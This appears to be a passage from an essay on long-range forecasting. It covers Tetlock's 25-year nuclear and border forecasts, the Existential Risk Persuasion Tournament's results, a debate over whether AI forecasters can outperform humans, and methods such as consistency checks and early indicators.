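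Muehlhauser commissioned a new study to improve on earlier ones, but it had some of the same faults. We therefore lack good evidence on long-range forecasting, but that doesn't mean it fails. Muehlhauser also checked the scores in Tetlock's early research, which people sometimes cite for the claim that experts are no better than chance five years out, and found a smaller decline in accuracy than he had assumed. The superforecasters' record doesn't help much in judging long-range forecasts, since most questions in the Good Judgment Project had horizons of one to six months.

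### Bombs and borders over 25 years

The best long-range test so far began as a side project to Tetlock's early research. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups, 13 people the first time and 34 the second, how likely each of 21 candidates (nearly all of them countries) was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to borders, such as a secession from Canada or a change between Russia and Ukraine. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers once the last ones had come due in 2022. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

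| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecaster has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual frequency of these events up to 2022, which nobody could have known in 1997. The nuclear specialists still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to the others. Their forecasts explained about half of the variation (R²) 25 years ahead. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and both groups' forecasts explained only about an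 eighth of the variation.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the spread of nuclear weapons is easier to forecast than secession because building a bomb depends on engineering that experts understand well, while they have no comparably good science of secession. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

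Those three countries are also the only ones that changed status, so the whole nuclear result depends on them. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give participants a reasonable chance of success, but the conditions were poor. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in multiples of 10%, so 65% of the answers were zero. The study makes it hard to maintain that nobody can predict anything 25 years ahead, but it gives little reason to expect success on questions where the engineering is unknown, as with most new technology.

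The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. Specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. There was no war, so the specialists got better scores. But if the real risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. If a war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others.

For questions like this, Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring the logarithm of the probability instead of using the Brier score. When a disaster happens, someone who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, barely different from the 0.94 for someone who gave it 3%. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 3.5. Logarithmic scoring gives forecasters a better reason not to dismiss disasters, but it can't reduce the number of questions below 325, since that calculation already uses logarithms.

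### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger project aimed to test whether accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over decades. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

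The participants then argued for months, with prize money for persuading others, but "neither side materially moved the other's views" (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

The exact figures should be treated with caution. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who worry about these risks more than most people do, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("one in how many?") instead of a percentage lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the Institute's employees guessed that the wording would matter less to tournament participants, which is plausible.

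By 2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
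| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They weren't, because the same rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. If that progress fully explains all four, the evidence is closer to that from a single question, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

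The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In all these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

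Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than predicting that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. That is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, and a rule that ignores disasters scores well until one occurs. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no sign that even the median was more accurate than extrapolating current trends.

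On its main question, the tournament has so far shown no connection between people's short-run scores and how worried they were about the long run. Each person's score on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, though, which could hide a modest connection. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's ceiling

The record so far leaves open how much better any forecaster could do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, suggests that the answer for geopolitics is "not much". Their argument goes like this:

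1. AI far surpasses people only at tasks where human limitations matter a great deal, as they do in chess.
2. In forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, much of the error is irreducible because chance plays a large part in the events themselves.
3. Trained people are already close to that limit.
4. So AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially if they work in teams and have simple automated tools.

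The magazine Prospect mentions a related view of theirs, that AI will probably remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions.

The second premise is right about some questions. The experiments with songs and the study of retweets found that luck could decide a great deal, and the same is probably true of an election with a half-point lead. But the role of luck varies enormously from question to question, as the difference between bombs and borders shows, and nobody has measured it for geopolitical questions in general.

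The third premise seems weaker. Human forecasting improved when researchers selected the best 2% of volunteers, and again when they put people in teams, so trained people weren't already at the limit. In Tetlock's long-range study, a formula designed to combine what different people knew beat every participant when it used everyone's forecasts over all three horizons, which suggests that each participant lacked some knowledge that others had. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they were talking about teams, which already share much of what their members know.

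Even a team of human forecasters can't read everything. De Neufville describes how Preseen's agent worked through Amharic election results that Ethiopia's election board had published as PDFs for one question in the Metaculus Cup, and followed Vatican newsletters for another. All of this was public, but few human forecasters would have made the effort to read it.

He also lists mistakes that AI forecasters still make. They can't open some web pages, they sometimes misapply probability, and they are sometimes too confident. He infers that they still have considerable room to improve. This is a good point, since a system that roughly ties with the best people despite avoidable mistakes should do better than them once somebody fixes those mistakes, though nobody knows by how much.

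Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have withdrawn their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform people at forecasting. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, advises institutions to prepare to react to effects of AI that nobody can foresee, and warns against "the false comfort of prediction". A critic's reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists their claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that have proved false or soon will. That is premature for forecasting, because AI that only matches people doesn't contradict the prediction.

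### Why a tie fits both views

An AI forecaster passes through a tie with people whether it is about to stop improving or not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trained people have a Brier score of 0.080 and that an AI gets closer each year to the lowest achievable score:

| Year | AI's score if the lowest possible is 0.075 | AI's score if the lowest possible is 0.030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
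| 1 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| 2 (tie with people) | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.058 |

Up to the tie, the two columns never differ by more than 0.007, a gap that a few hundred questions could easily fail to detect, and they separate only in the later years. In reality, AI is at about year 2, and the tiny change in the bots' results against the Metaculus professionals between spring and summer 2026 is consistent with either column.

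Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things, says he has never found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He proposes waiting to see, and expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. That seems optimistic. If AI pulls far ahead of human forecasters, the ceiling argument is wrong, but if it levels off near human performance, irreducible uncertainty is only one possible reason. Language models might also stall because they are copying people, since they learn from what people write and, on many questions, can see a market price that people set.

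The prediction's wording also makes it hard to settle. "Meaningfully" has no number attached, like "reliable" in the weather forecast of 1964. It isn't clear which tools count as simple enough, and trained people who never consult an AI may soon be hard to find.

Tetlock and colleagues propose that both sides in such disputes commit themselves to predictions beforehand. For example, sceptics might predict that the advantage of expertise in forecasting more than five years ahead is zero, give or take 0.1 on a standard scale, and optimists that it is 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear specialists' advantage was 0.4. That differs from the sceptics' prediction by four times their margin and from the optimists' by 1.3 times theirs, so the sceptics would have to change their minds more. Narayanan and Kapoor could similarly name the gap in Brier scores that they would accept as meaningful.

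### Practising on the past

Developers could test long-range forecasts without waiting years by training an AI only on old text and asking it to predict what came next. A model whose data stopped in 2010 could forecast the following decade and be scored the same day. Start-ups already do something similar over shorter periods to improve their bots.

Such tests have problems besides the risk of leaks. If someone tries a hundred versions of a bot on the same questions, the best one will owe some of its score to luck, so they need fresh questions to find out how good it is. A model that has read nothing written after 2010 would also have much less to learn from than current models.

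A forecasting bot has little historical data to practise on for long horizons. There have been five separate 25-year periods since 1900, and events within each one share causes such as a world war. A bot might still learn something useful about how long vaccines take to develop or how often borders move. But it couldn't learn the risk of human extinction this way. However high that risk was, the historical record would contain no human extinction, because nobody would have been left to record one.

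### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors show up immediately, because related forecasts have to be consistent. Suppose an AI gives a 7% chance that the rate of colds will halve before 2040, and a 5% chance that it will halve before 2045. Anything that happens before 2040 also happens before 2045, so at least one of the two figures is wrong by a percentage point or more.

Steady risks allow a stricter check. If a disaster has the same chance f every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in T years is

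1 − (1 − f)^T

If the annual probability f of an event is 1%, the chance of it happening at least once in a century is 63.4%. Adding the yearly probabilities gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%.

Tetlock and colleagues used a formula to work out what each person's 10-year and 25-year forecasts should have been, given their five-year forecasts. The actual forecasts differed from the formula's results by about 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition by about 10. When a five-year forecast was 10% or more, people mostly raised it too little for the longer periods. The researchers also report that the nuclear specialists, who were more accurate, came closest to the formula. This is weak evidence that consistency goes with accuracy, because expertise made no significant difference to consistency in their regression (p = 0.31). The formula can also be wrong, since the risk of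 a border war may rise from one year to the next.

Consistency checks suit AI forecasters because a developer can put hundreds of related questions to the same model in separate conversations, so that it can't adjust later answers to match earlier ones. But passing them is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance each year and a 63% chance over the century is consistent, even if the real yearly chance is a hundred times smaller. A model trained to pass the checks might learn to calculate all its answers from one wrong estimate.

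### Early signs

Forecasters can also split a long-range forecast into steps, some of which resolve sooner. Suppose the 7% for colds was the product of a 35% chance that a treatment succeeds in trials by 2032, a 50% chance that regulators then approve it in time, and a 40% chance that enough people use it. The first step resolves eight years early, and if the trials succeed, the forecast rises to 20%. But the trials can't show whether the 40% was reasonable, and how people will behave may be the hardest part to forecast.

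Early signs can also mislead. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. The first gives the regime only a 20% chance of surviving, but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The second gives it a 90% chance of surviving, but only a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The regime survived, which favoured the second person by 4.5 to 1. Then it tested a bomb in 2006, which favoured the first by the same amount. Anyone who picked a forecaster on the early sign alone would have preferred the one who thought a surviving regime probably wouldn't get the bomb.

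An early sign can help settle a dispute only if the two sides give it different probabilities. If a forecaster who is worried about AI gives some event in 2028 a 60% chance and an unworried one gives it 20%, its occurrence would favour the worried forecaster's view by 3 to 1. If both give it 40%, the outcome can't help decide between them. The persuasion tournament had this problem, because its most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators while disagreeing about extinction. Organisers of future tournaments would have to look for short-run questions on which the two sides disagree.

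The Forecasting Research Institute is also trying to measure skill without waiting for outcomes, by scoring how well participants predict each other's forecasts. Those who were best at this gave lower chances of catastrophe from every source. But the measure rewards knowing what other forecasters think, even when they are wrong. In 2022, they thought an AI gold medal in mathematics by 2025 was very unlikely.
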